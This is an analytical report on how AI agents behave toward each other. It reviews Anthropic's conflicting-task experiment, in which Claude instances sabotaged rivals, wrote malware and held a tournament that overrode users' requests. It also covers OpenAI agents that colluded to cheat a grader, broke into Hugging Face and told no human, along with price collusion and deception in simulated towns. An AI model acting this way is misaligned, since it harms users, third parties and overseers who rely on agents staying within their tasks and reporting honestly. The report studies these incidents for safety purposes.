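Coreworld failed largely because random changes broke its programs. Kumar and colleagues, at MIT and the company Sakana AI, replaced the random changes with a language model. They gave the model a short manual for Core War's language and asked it to write new warriors or improve existing ones. They then tested the results in a simulator and kept the best of each kind.

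The model wrote weak warriors on its own. A single warrior written without any selection beat, on average, 1.7% of 294 warriors written by people. Kumar and colleagues then evolved a separate warrior against each human opponent, using 1,000 rounds of changes and tests. Together, the evolved warriors could beat 89% of the human ones and beat or tie with 96%. Most of that improvement came from selection, which depended on the model producing changes that worked often enough.

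Each of these warriors could beat or tie with only about 28% of the human-written warriors, so it had mostly adapted to the opponent it had evolved against. Kumar and colleagues then required each new warrior to fight a growing set of earlier winners. Over successive rounds, the warriors did better against human-written opponents they had never faced, and one beat 80% of them. Facing up to ten earlier winners, rather than only the latest, also produced 77% fewer circular contests, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

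Warriors from 96 separate runs gradually came to perform more alike, although their code remained just as varied. The tendency was weak and appeared only when Kumar and colleagues combined many runs. Change also slowed within each run, partly because the design added each new opponent to a growing list, so each addition made less difference.

This result is compatible with the one from Avida, where opponents increased diversity. Zaman measured the variety of hosts within one population, where being common was a disadvantage because it attracted parasites, whereas Kumar and colleagues compared the winners of separate runs, where a warrior lost nothing by resembling others. If AI agents faced similar pressures, general competition might make their behaviour more alike, while attacks on whichever type was most common might make it more varied. Defenders who looked only at code might also miss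 growing similarity in behaviour.

The experiment left no room for cooperation, because the surviving warriors divided a fixed reward at each moment, so every warrior did better when others stopped. It also used little of a modern model's ability. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, and didn't show it how its warriors had lost. Early tests with larger models brought no significant improvement, but the most capable models of late 2026 are much stronger than any available at the time of those tests.

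### What these experiments leave out

All of these programs ran in closed environments. Ray used a virtual computer because he thought that programs evolving in a real computer's own language might become viruses or worms, which would be hard to eradicate because their code kept changing. On a virtual computer they were only data, no more dangerous than a text file. He also doubted that programs in an ordinary machine language could evolve much. Kumar and colleagues likewise chose Core War partly because its programs can't run outside the simulator.

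Experiments in closed worlds can't settle some of the most important questions about AI agents. Tierra's memory stayed about 80% full whatever its organisms did to one another, because the reaper removed organisms only when space ran short. The experiments can therefore show which types replaced others, but they provide little evidence about whether rivalry would reduce a population that could still spread to new machines, which is mainly how Kimwolf grew. Stringmol provides more evidence, since exploitation emptied whole worlds there, but it had no unused territory beyond the grid. These systems also had no defenders who studied a program and tried to remove it.

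The programs were also tiny and had no foresight. A parasite in Tierra began when an accident removed 35 instructions from a program. An AI agent could work out in advance that another agent's resources would be useful, and offer something in return. It might also foresee that a parasite that kills all its hosts will die too. So although parasites destroyed the copiers in Stringmol, AI agents wouldn't necessarily make the same mistake.

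Experimenters also decided which interactions were possible. Ray protected programs' memory, so they couldn't delete one another. In Avida, as *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains, a host can't evolve into a parasite or a parasite into a host. Predators can evolve there from ordinary organisms, but Fortuna and colleagues note that they do so by acquiring an attack instruction, which someone has to include in the language. Jha and colleagues set how much a program gave up to steal, and gave every program full access to its partner's memory. They acknowledge that many real systems restrict such access.

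Vostinar and colleagues say the only way to find out whether a result is general is to look for it in many different systems. By that standard, the evidence that parasites arise easily is fairly strong, because they appeared in both Tierra and Stringmol, which work quite differently. The evidence for cooperation without memory is weaker, since it comes from one new experiment and a simplified model based on it.

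Many of these worlds also stopped producing novelty. Under pressure to be small, Tierra's organisms became much more efficient, and the best copied themselves in 146 steps instead of 839. But one run got stuck at 22 instructions and others at 27 or 30, and they didn't improve with more time. In Avida, hosts ended up at about the same average complexity whether they began with the hardest function or the easiest.

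Some of these limits came from the size of the worlds. Vostinar and colleagues report that when Zaman later gave Avida's organisms many more functions and more room, diversity kept increasing with no apparent limit. The internet has far more room than any version of Avida, and people keep adding devices and software to it, so competing AI agents might keep finding new ways to exploit each other for longer than digital organisms did.

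## AI agents given conflicting tasks on the same system

Digital organisms evolved to exploit one another through copying errors, without any information about what their rivals were doing. An AI agent can notice that something keeps undoing its work, infer a likely cause and act on it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes the most direct test so far of what agents do when this happens.

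The researchers started three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine ran a backend, the part of a website or app that users don't see, written in Python. The researchers told one instance to rewrite the backend in Rust, another to rewrite it in Go, and the third to rewrite it in TypeScript. At first, no instance had any indication that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each of six models.

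### How the conflict escalated

An instance that had installed its Rust version might later find a Go version running instead, and nothing in its instructions explained why. Anthropic found that instances of every model quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, although each was following a user's instructions.

The instances then began to protect their own work and sabotage the others'. Some wrote programs that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and some disabled rivals' accounts on the shared machine. Others disguised their programs as something harmless or as another agent's work. Anthropic describes some of the code as increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware.

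The conflict probably escalated partly because defence was hard to tell from attack. A program that automatically restores the Rust version also removes the Go version every time it runs. The instance working on Go sees only that its work keeps disappearing. If it responds with a similar program, the first instance has new evidence of an enemy, so the conflict can escalate even if neither started out hostile.

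The instances' written reasoning supports this interpretation. One instance of Mythos Preview considered removing the others' access and noted that this would be "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that against an endless series of replacements that would leave the backend unusable. The results resemble the evictions among malware families, but Mirai's developers had chosen in advance which programs it would remove, while nobody had told these instances to remove anyone.

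### How the episodes ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one instance locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and in a truce only if all three agreed to a resolution. The fourth group contained the episodes that never settled.

The two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, fought the most. Business Insider, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage Each Other*, reported that they settled about 60% of their episodes by force. They also left dozens of episodes unsettled after four hours, while Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly finished within two hours. Mythos 5 ended 98% of its episodes (about 118 of 120) in a truce, and Sonnet 5 had the next highest share.

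In many of the truces, the instances left messages explaining the conflict and apologising for the damage. They removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. An instance of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" while it had behaved badly.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was because it records only how each episode ended. In some episodes, an instance of Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 first won by force, then restored the others' access and negotiated. Anthropic counted these as truces. It says Mythos-class models "often" locked others out before resolving the conflict, but gives no number. It concludes that models more skilled at carrying out tasks don't necessarily coordinate better and can use force sooner.

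This order of events matters more for independently released agents than it did in the test. An instance that disables an account can enable it again an hour later, but an agent that deletes a rival and the only copy of its memory from a stranger's server can't offer it a truce. The same first move could therefore lead to a truce on Anthropic's machines and to permanent eviction elsewhere. Agents that nobody controls would also have no human to ask for help.

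Anthropic tested only identical instances against each other, which may have made agreement easier. If one instance thinks of a truce, the other two are likely to find the idea reasonable too. But similar agents don't always cooperate. In another Anthropic experiment, agents that could talk to one another played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. Nobody seems to have run the conflicting-tasks experiment with a Mythos 5 instance against an Opus 4.6 instance, where one might propose a truce while the other kept attacking.

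### A tournament to choose the winner

In several episodes, instances of Mythos 5 agreed to settle the conflict with a performance test. Each would write a version of the backend in its own language, and they would keep the fastest or most efficient one. In the episode that Anthropic describes most fully, Rust won, and the instances working on Go and TypeScript handed over the codebase and stopped pursuing their users' requests.

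The instance working on Rust had proposed the contest because it expected to win. In its reasoning, it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned against appearing to choose measures that favoured it. The contest still had advantages over a fight, because it gave the losers a result they could check and left a working backend. Criminals reached similar bargains through deposits and payment on delivery, whereas these instances needed only a test that all three would accept.

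*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, an essay about the experiment, objects that the truce failed the users who had delegated work to the agents, because two of the three lost what they had asked for through an agreement they had no part in. Any outcome would have disappointed two users, since the backend could not be in three languages. The stronger part of the objection is that the users should have made the choice. They still could where the instances stopped and asked for a human, but not where the instances held a tournament.

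The same behaviour could have a different effect among independently released agents. If each agent was pursuing a harmful instruction, the winner of a tournament would be left to pursue its own unopposed. The people affected would benefit from the losers' withdrawal only if the losers stayed idle.

### How artificial the conflict was

The researchers chose tasks that could not all succeed and gave every instance administrator access to the shared machine. The same essay argues that ordinary users rarely encounter both conditions together, so the experiment shows how a conflict unfolds but not how often conflicts arise. The 98% is therefore not a forecast for agents at work in companies. The essay also notes that Anthropic tested only its own models and published the results as a blog post, without a formal paper or code. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment,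 but it doesn't describe the case.

This objection is right about frequency but is weaker against the finding about escalation, because a model that makes peace only when it lacks the means to win isn't especially peaceful. Seemant Sehgal, the founder of the security company BreachLock, went further in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, calling conflict a "foreseeable outcome" when autonomous systems have competing goals and the means to act on them. Independently released agents might well have both, since their instructions would come from different people and an agent that had taken over a host might have full control of it.

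A later study, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), removed the most artificial features. It gave agents everyday jobs that required them to share something with other people's agents, such as a budget or a group food order. It tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four environments with simulated users. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

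Agents can therefore get in each other's way even when their instructions are compatible. But the harm was much milder than in Anthropic's experiment, and some of it looks like inattention rather than rivalry. When Paliskara and colleagues made agents read their messages before placing a food order, this fixed more failed orders than retrying alone did.

### Competition for a limited supply

Agents can also harm each other without noticing that they have rivals. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. No agent attacked another, but together they made the queue almost useless by flooding it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

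*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) studied a milder form of scarcity. Five agents, each running on a different small model, shared a simulated economy for 30 rounds. An agent used energy for every token (roughly a word or part of one) it generated. If its energy reached zero, it stopped working until another agent donated some. In each round an agent could attempt an exam question, donate energy or do nothing. A correct answer earned 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, depending on the question's difficulty, and agents who correctly answered the same question split the reward.

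The cost of a response was

*C* = 0.015 × *T* × √*S*

where *T* is the number of tokens and *S* is the model's size in billions of weights. A response of 4,000 tokens cost a model of size 4 about 120 units and a model of size 9 about 180. Three of the models had a size of 4, and the other two had sizes of 8 and 9. In one version, Hansen and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own energy. In the other, they told each agent to maximise the total energy of the group. They ran each version five times, and later repeated both with half as many questions. The table gives the average number of rounds for which each agent stayed active.

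| Model | Size | Competing | Cooperating | Competing, half the questions | Cooperating, half the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 4 | 30.0 | 23.8 | 30.0 | 23.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 4 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 14.0 | 19.2 | 9.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 7.2 | 9.8 |

The small models outlasted the large ones in every version. The large models spent more energy per token, but that explains only part of the difference. When competing, the largest model spent 451 units of energy a round and Gemma spent 127. Given the per-token rates, the largest model must have generated more than twice as many tokens as Gemma. It gained only 0.38 units for each unit it spent.

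The agents never donated when competing, but when cooperating they donated, mainly to revive the two large models, which received 59 donations over the five runs. Gemma used 29% of its actions to donate and ran out of energy in two of the five runs, which never happened to it under competition.

This generosity probably worked against the agents' assigned goal. The largest model earned only 0.36 units per unit spent in the cooperative version, so giving it 100 units would have returned about 36 to the group. The total might have been higher if the small models had let the large ones stay inactive. Telling the agents to cooperate changed whom they helped, but it didn't make them good at judging whether the help was worthwhile.

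The donations also depended on the pricing. Agents gave energy only to revive others. When Hansen and colleagues charged every model the same price per token, no agent ran out of energy and none donated, whichever goal they had.

Discussion helped the agents avoid choosing the same questions. Without it, clashes in a competitive run rose from about 13 to 21. But discussion also used energy, and the largest model stayed active for about 16 rounds without it, compared with 5 rounds with it. Independently released agents that paid for their own computing would also have to choose between spending resources on negotiation and losing them by getting in each other's way.

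Halving the number of questions did not cause a collapse, but this may be due more to the design than to the agents, since six questions were still enough for each of the five agents to have its own. A server with room for only one large model would create a much more severe shortage.

Hansen and colleagues also let agents commit sabotage by spending 10 units to make one question worthless to everyone. Only the model of size 8 did this, four times in all, and only when competing. The low number is only limited reassurance, because sabotage used up the agent's turn and earned it nothing, whereas a cryptocurrency miner gains from evicting others. Agents also found cheaper ways to serve themselves. When competing, they more often advised several others to attempt the same question, and they sometimes asked for donations.

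### Emergence AI's simulated towns

In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company Emergence AI put agents together for much longer and gave them many more ways to treat each other well or badly. Ten agents lived in a simulated town for 15 days and could choose from more than 120 actions. They could talk, write articles, propose laws and vote. They could also punch each other, steal credits and set fire to buildings, although the rules prohibited all three.

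The researchers ran five copies of the town. Four copies each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth used a mixture of the four models. Emergence AI's announcement of the study, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, gives the following results.

| Model running the agents | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, within about four days |
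| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, examined the published logs and concluded that the deaths, including those of the Grok agents, seemed to come from lack of energy, not from crime. Agents died when their energy ran out or when the others voted to remove them. The town with the most crime kept all its agents, while all the agents died in the town with two crimes. In the researchers' own version of the town, agents sometimes ran out of energy while they still had credits to buy more, because they stopped recharging. A population of real agents could likewise fail because its members didn't maintain themselves, and an observer might wrongly blame its rivals.

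Emergence AI's most prominent claim is that Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but took up intimidation and theft when they shared a town with agents that ran on other models. The company suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence is one agent's behavior on one day. The mixed town had two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, and Lovely committed no crimes. On the tenth day, Kade threatened an agent called Flora once and stole from it twice. Flora, which ran on Gemini, had already burned down Kade's home twice and the town library twice.

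Kade committed the three acts over 4,122 actions in the mixed town. The agent with the same role in the all-Claude town committed none in 1,826, but at Kade's rate it would have committed only about one, so the difference is weak evidence of any change. Kade acted only against Flora, which had repeatedly attacked it, and the all-Claude town had no agent like Flora. This looks more like retaliation than a new norm. Akkil and colleagues also call the acts retaliatory, although they treat them as an example of drifting norms too.

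The larger change was a fall in crime among the more violent models. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one, while the rate for Gemini agents fell from 5.3% to 4.2%. Mixing the models therefore seems to have reduced crime by the violent ones more than it increased crime by the peaceful one, and Emergence AI likewise suggests that a mixture may soften escalation. The mixed town still wasn't safe, and two Gemini agents committed 91% of the crimes that Akkil and colleagues break down by agent. That breakdown covers 237 crimes, while the announcement gives 352 for the same town, so the exact counts are uncertain.

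The Claude town had no crime, but some of its agents deceived others. Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious statements against the record of who held credits. They confirmed 18 cases in which a Claude agent begged for credits by falsely claiming to have none, more than in any other town. In the mixed town they confirmed 12 deceptions, none of them by the two Claude agents. An agent that lives on donations it gets by lying is closer to a parasite than to a predator, and its behavior wouldn't show up in a count of punches and fires.

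### Which results depend on the setup

The instructions in Emergence AI's town gave agents reasons to fight. They listed punching and intimidation among the ways to regain influence, one of an agent's four needs, but classed physical violence as a crime. They described theft as an illegal and risky way to get credits. Some roles encouraged conflict more strongly, such as that of Anchor, the "conflict mediator", whose job was to manufacture "productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, crime in fact brought nothing of value, influence had no effect, and nobody punished offenders.

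The researchers' own version of the town helps to separate these causes. They ran it 79 times under various rules, with all ten agents on a newer Grok model. Anchor committed 827 of 917 crimes in one study and 233 of 272 in the next, where victims could report crimes from anywhere. The researchers had made crime profitable by then, but removing its effect on influence did not clearly change the amount of crime. The text of one role seems to have mattered much more than the rewards.

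That text didn't determine the outcome alone. Behaviour depended on the combination of model and role, and probably on chance. In Emergence AI's mixed town, Anchor ran on Gemini and committed only three crimes, while two other Gemini agents with less aggressive roles committed 216. Akkil and colleagues found that agents in Kade's role committed crimes in 0.07% of their actions when Claude ran them in the mixed town and in 3.6% when Grok ran them in the all-Grok town. Two of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' runs had identical rules and no enforcement, yet one had 33 crimes and the other had none. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run for each town, although they say the general pattern held when they repeated the runs.

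Retaliation varied too. In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one organisation cheat. It hid its own agents' crimes and had innocent agents from the other two punished 55 times. The victims filed more complaints over time, but they didn't retaliate, and none proposed to remove an agent of the cheating organisation. They had been told that the system would refuse any crime, so they had less reason to try than Kade did. The researchers designed the system they were testing, so they have an interest in showing that it works, but they had predicted a different result.

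The studies also differed in what an agent could gain by harming another. On Anthropic's server, only one version of the backend could survive, and an instance with administrator access could secure its own by locking the others out. In the Energy Society, sabotage used up a turn and brought no reward. Agents locked each other out in the first setup and almost never sabotaged each other in the second, as one would expect if they responded to incentives. But the studies used different models, which could also explain the difference. In the town, Anchor kept committing crimes after penalties meant to deter them, which suggests that agents don't always respond to incentives. The median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one hour of simulated time.

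Models behaved differently from one another under the same rules both on Anthropic's server and in Emergence AI's towns, so of all the results, this one is the least likely to be a product of any one setup. A defender who knew that several agents had reached the same host, but not which models they ran on or what instructions they had, would therefore have little basis for predicting what they would do.

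All these studies also left out selection, the process that decided which digital organisms lasted. The number of agents never grew, and no agent's success produced more agents like it. Mythos 5 instances could therefore restore a rival's access after winning without being displaced by a model that never would. On open networks, agents that kept their rivals locked out might take over more hosts than agents that let them back in, even if they were less common at first.

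## Agents that cooperated without being told to

When Anthropic gave three instances of one model conflicting tasks, they sabotaged each other. In July 2026, however, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI, most of them also instances of a single model, cooperated for days without being told to. OpenAI had meant to isolate each agent during a cybersecurity test, but the agents found a way to exchange messages, helped one another try to cheat, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. This is the best-documented case of unsanctioned cooperation, in which agents work together when their developers meant them to work separately.

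Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

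These agents had one owner, so they weren't released independently. A large share of them stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because something outside the group shut them down. They are still relevant to agents without an owner because they organised themselves while nobody was directing them.

### The obstacle they shared

The test, called ExploitGym, gave each agent a program with a known weakness and asked it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so agents mostly looked for help when they were stuck.

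Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag without solving the task. But some of them had read the paper that describes the test, and they concluded that the grader would also check how they had got the flag. Agents with quite different tasks therefore all needed to make the grader believe they had followed the rules, and a trick that worked for one would probably work for all of them.

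The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version made no such check, so an agent could have passed by just submitting the flag. The mistake was hard to discover because an agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer and couldn't tell the others what had happened. The group stayed together for days because of a problem that didn't exist.

The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for data that might reveal how the grader worked. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

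| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of them expected to learn something that would help with their own tasks, and only a fifth mentioned helping others. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, so small differences between the rows mean little.

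### How the group divided its work

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Most of the early messages were questions and requests, but within a day some agents were assigning work to others. The busiest organiser had taken over the notes of an agent that had the same task but could do less further work before OpenAI would stop it. This organiser sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. Many of the recipients passed on parts of their work. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that started with this organiser.

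It played only a small part in the attack on Hugging Face, though. Other agents coordinated that attack, dividing the work into what they called lanes. Activity fell sharply when the attack's main coordinators stopped running on July 12. By then the attack had also produced no useful information about the grader, so it is hard to say how much the group depended on its organisers.

The agents also developed rules for shared property. An agent could declare itself the owner of a file, post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or post VETO to block a proposal. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was supposed to do that. It looked at how an earlier agent had handled a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned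 and thanked the agent.

Other agents followed the rules only as a formality. One announced a riskier step, allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came.

Impersonation became a worry on July 13, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Anyone could post under any name, so some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, which proves that the sender holds a particular secret key. At least 19 agents published the means to check their signatures, and together they sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

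The agents started signing messages only after most of the group had gone, so signatures can't explain how it held together during the attack. They are relevant to whether independently released agents could recognise a past trading partner, because these agents found a partial solution within hours of noticing the problem. The solution is partial because a signature doesn't show that the sender is honest, and any copy of an agent that has the key can also sign.

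Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several goals that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. Cooperation doesn't always help this much. Anthropic had agents look for security weaknesses in open-source software, with 45 sharing a forum and others working separately. In the parts of the software that both searched, the two methods found about as many weaknesses for the same amount of computation. The agents with the forum found 266 in total and the separate agents found 21, but those with the forum used about four times as much computation, and about half of their finds were in parts where the separate agents had not been told to look.

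### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. The organisers appointed recruiters to find agents whose budgets were almost used up and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer, 53927, agreed to try an experiment that might crash it permanently. It announced the experiment and never reported back. Ten minutes later, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

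Volunteers were sometimes reluctant. The agent KAM1196A promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that KAM1196A had nothing left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A appears to have run the experiment after weighing its remaining budget against fairness and the benefit to the group.

The agents that made these apparent sacrifices often thought they had little to lose. Many believed that the grader would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen the flag. One agent hesitated because it had a very large budget left, but then decided, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that had first proposed one kind of risky experiment, however, expected to pass. It judged that the experiment would add too little to what the group already knew, and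 cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting its answer.

Having little to lose can't fully explain why the agents helped, since they also had nothing to gain. Several agents wrote that they would never see the results and called their help altruistic. Wijk and colleagues also saw little sign of agents taking the group's discoveries without contributing. In Tierra, cheaters eventually invaded the cooperating organisms, but only after many generations of copying and mutation, which the OpenAI agents didn't go through.

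### Quarrels and refusals

Agents repeatedly got in each other's way. One found that somebody had changed a shared file despite its HOLD, so its next job would run the wrong code. It suspected a "reckless or malign" agent, in the investigators' paraphrase, and decided to change the file back and post a veto. OpenAI quotes a complaint about another agent whose programs were blocking a queue: "They ignored our pause requests." Earlier in July, agents had sent so much traffic through one of OpenAI's internal services that it stopped working, and they lost the service they had been using to communicate.

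None of the conflicts in the two accounts grew into the cycle of lockouts and sabotage seen in Anthropic's experiment, where the agents had tasks that could not all succeed. In the two accounts, an agent that lost a file or a place in a queue still had the same goal as the agent that caused the loss.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent's justification for continuing was "task impossible, peers doing it".

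Wijk and colleagues found a single agent that refused to take part at all. It concluded that another agent was acting maliciously and that it should stay away. OpenAI says that "some agents" withdrew and quotes two pieces of reasoning, one calling the attack "clearly unethical". Neither account gives a total, but refusals were evidently rare. According to OpenAI, a few agents went further and took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

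Other agents objected to particular methods. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the group to approve or veto the idea. Another vetoed it because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied. The agent that vetoed it appears to be the same one that had found the way into Hugging Face.

No agent reported the attack to a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, while others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the group were the proper authority.

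### Why they may have cooperated

OpenAI attributes the cooperation to training. It teaches its models to split work among several agents and to exchange information through an official tool. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model, and found rare cases in which agents without that tool had improvised a way to collaborate. Training had then reinforced the behaviour. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) in August that he was "not so surprised" by the agents' collusion, because agent collaboration is a trend in the industry. Hugging Face hosts spaces where people can add their agents to a joint project.

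Training to work under other agents would also explain why many agents so readily took orders. One agent stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as permission and continued. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, so later models may behave differently.

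In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson says the problem may be fairly easy to reduce if this explanation is right. He would be more worried if models had learned cooperation as a generally useful strategy. He also expects groups like this one to drift towards more ambitious goals, although the OpenAI agents never pursued any beyond their test.

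The agents may also have cooperated easily because they were nearly identical, which would have helped them find each other and agree on conventions. When Anthropic started 30 agents on one programming project at the same time, 18 of them independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. Similarity could also help an argument for misbehaving spread from copy to copy. But similarity can't be enough for cooperation, since the instances that fought over Anthropic's backend were also identical.

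The remaining explanation is common incentives. The stuck agents all wanted the same trick, and as far as the published accounts show, one agent's success did not hurt the others. Common incentives fit the reasons the agents gave for joining better than concern for the group does. They don't easily explain why some agents ran experiments whose results they would never see, so training or similarity probably contributed too.

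Anderson also points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, only 6% of them ever used the board, and the 90% who joined the attack are a share of that group. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of how an average agent would respond to an invitation.

The investigators say their evidence is limited. They spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the research model themselves and did not study how its behaviour arose in training. They estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The records were so long that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident, did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that these agents made errors and may have exaggerated how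 well the group was coordinated.

OpenAI could also remove confidential information from Wijk and colleagues' report, though they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also say they were aware while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

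### Two other cases

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described a smaller case from the same month in its *Incident Report*. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and gave the agents internet access. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had created, and later agents found and used them. Most of the unauthorised actions in this test came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, so unsanctioned cooperation probably isn't confined to OpenAI's models.

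Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour at several developers may mean it is stubborn rather than a quirk of one company's training. He was talking about unauthorised actions in general. The evidence on cooperation is thinner, because AISI describes only a handful of events in a test it had deliberately made permissive.

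In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents also turned a small German wiki for programmers into a message board. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published the original research, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, on September 4, as the programmer Simon Willison reported. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* reports 15,000 to 18,000 edits over three months.

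The agents used the wiki to share test answers, among other things, and resisted the moderator's attempts to remove their posts. Cooperation there seems to have been looser than in July. The wiki received about five messages per name, compared with nearly 60 messages and files per agent on the later board. An agent may have used several names on the wiki, so the number of messages per agent there could be higher.

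Other researchers soon found more places where this had happened. Nolan (2026) reported on some of them five days later in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. OpenAI called the wiki case a misalignment incident, meaning its models had departed from people's instructions.

The wiki's owner and Hugging Face were both bystanders who gained nothing from the agents' cooperation and had to clean up after it.

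### Sellers that stopped competing

One agent's success did not harm the others in the Hugging Face incident, but Anthropic tested a situation in which it would. Between three and eight agents sold goods in a simulated market. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and Anthropic told each to maximise its own profit. In this setup, which economists call a Bertrand game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so each seller has a reason to undercut the others until hardly any profit is left.

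When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents watched each other's public listings and matched prices to the penny.

An invented example shows why this can be profitable. Suppose two sellers buy at 10, sell at 14 and split 100 customers evenly, so each earns 200 a round. If one cuts its price to 13, it gets every customer and earns 300 that round. But the other will then match the price, and both will earn 150 a round from then on. The seller that cut its price gains 100 once and loses 50 in every later round, so by the third of those rounds it has earned less in total than if it had kept its price at 14.

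The agents therefore didn't need to care about each other, or even talk, as long as they expected to meet again and could see what the others were doing. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, since sellers with equal costs would also reach the same price if they competed hard. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far the price stayed above the wholesale price, which Anthropic doesn't report for the version without communication. The version with a private channel is clearer evidence of collusion because the agents put their agreement in writing.

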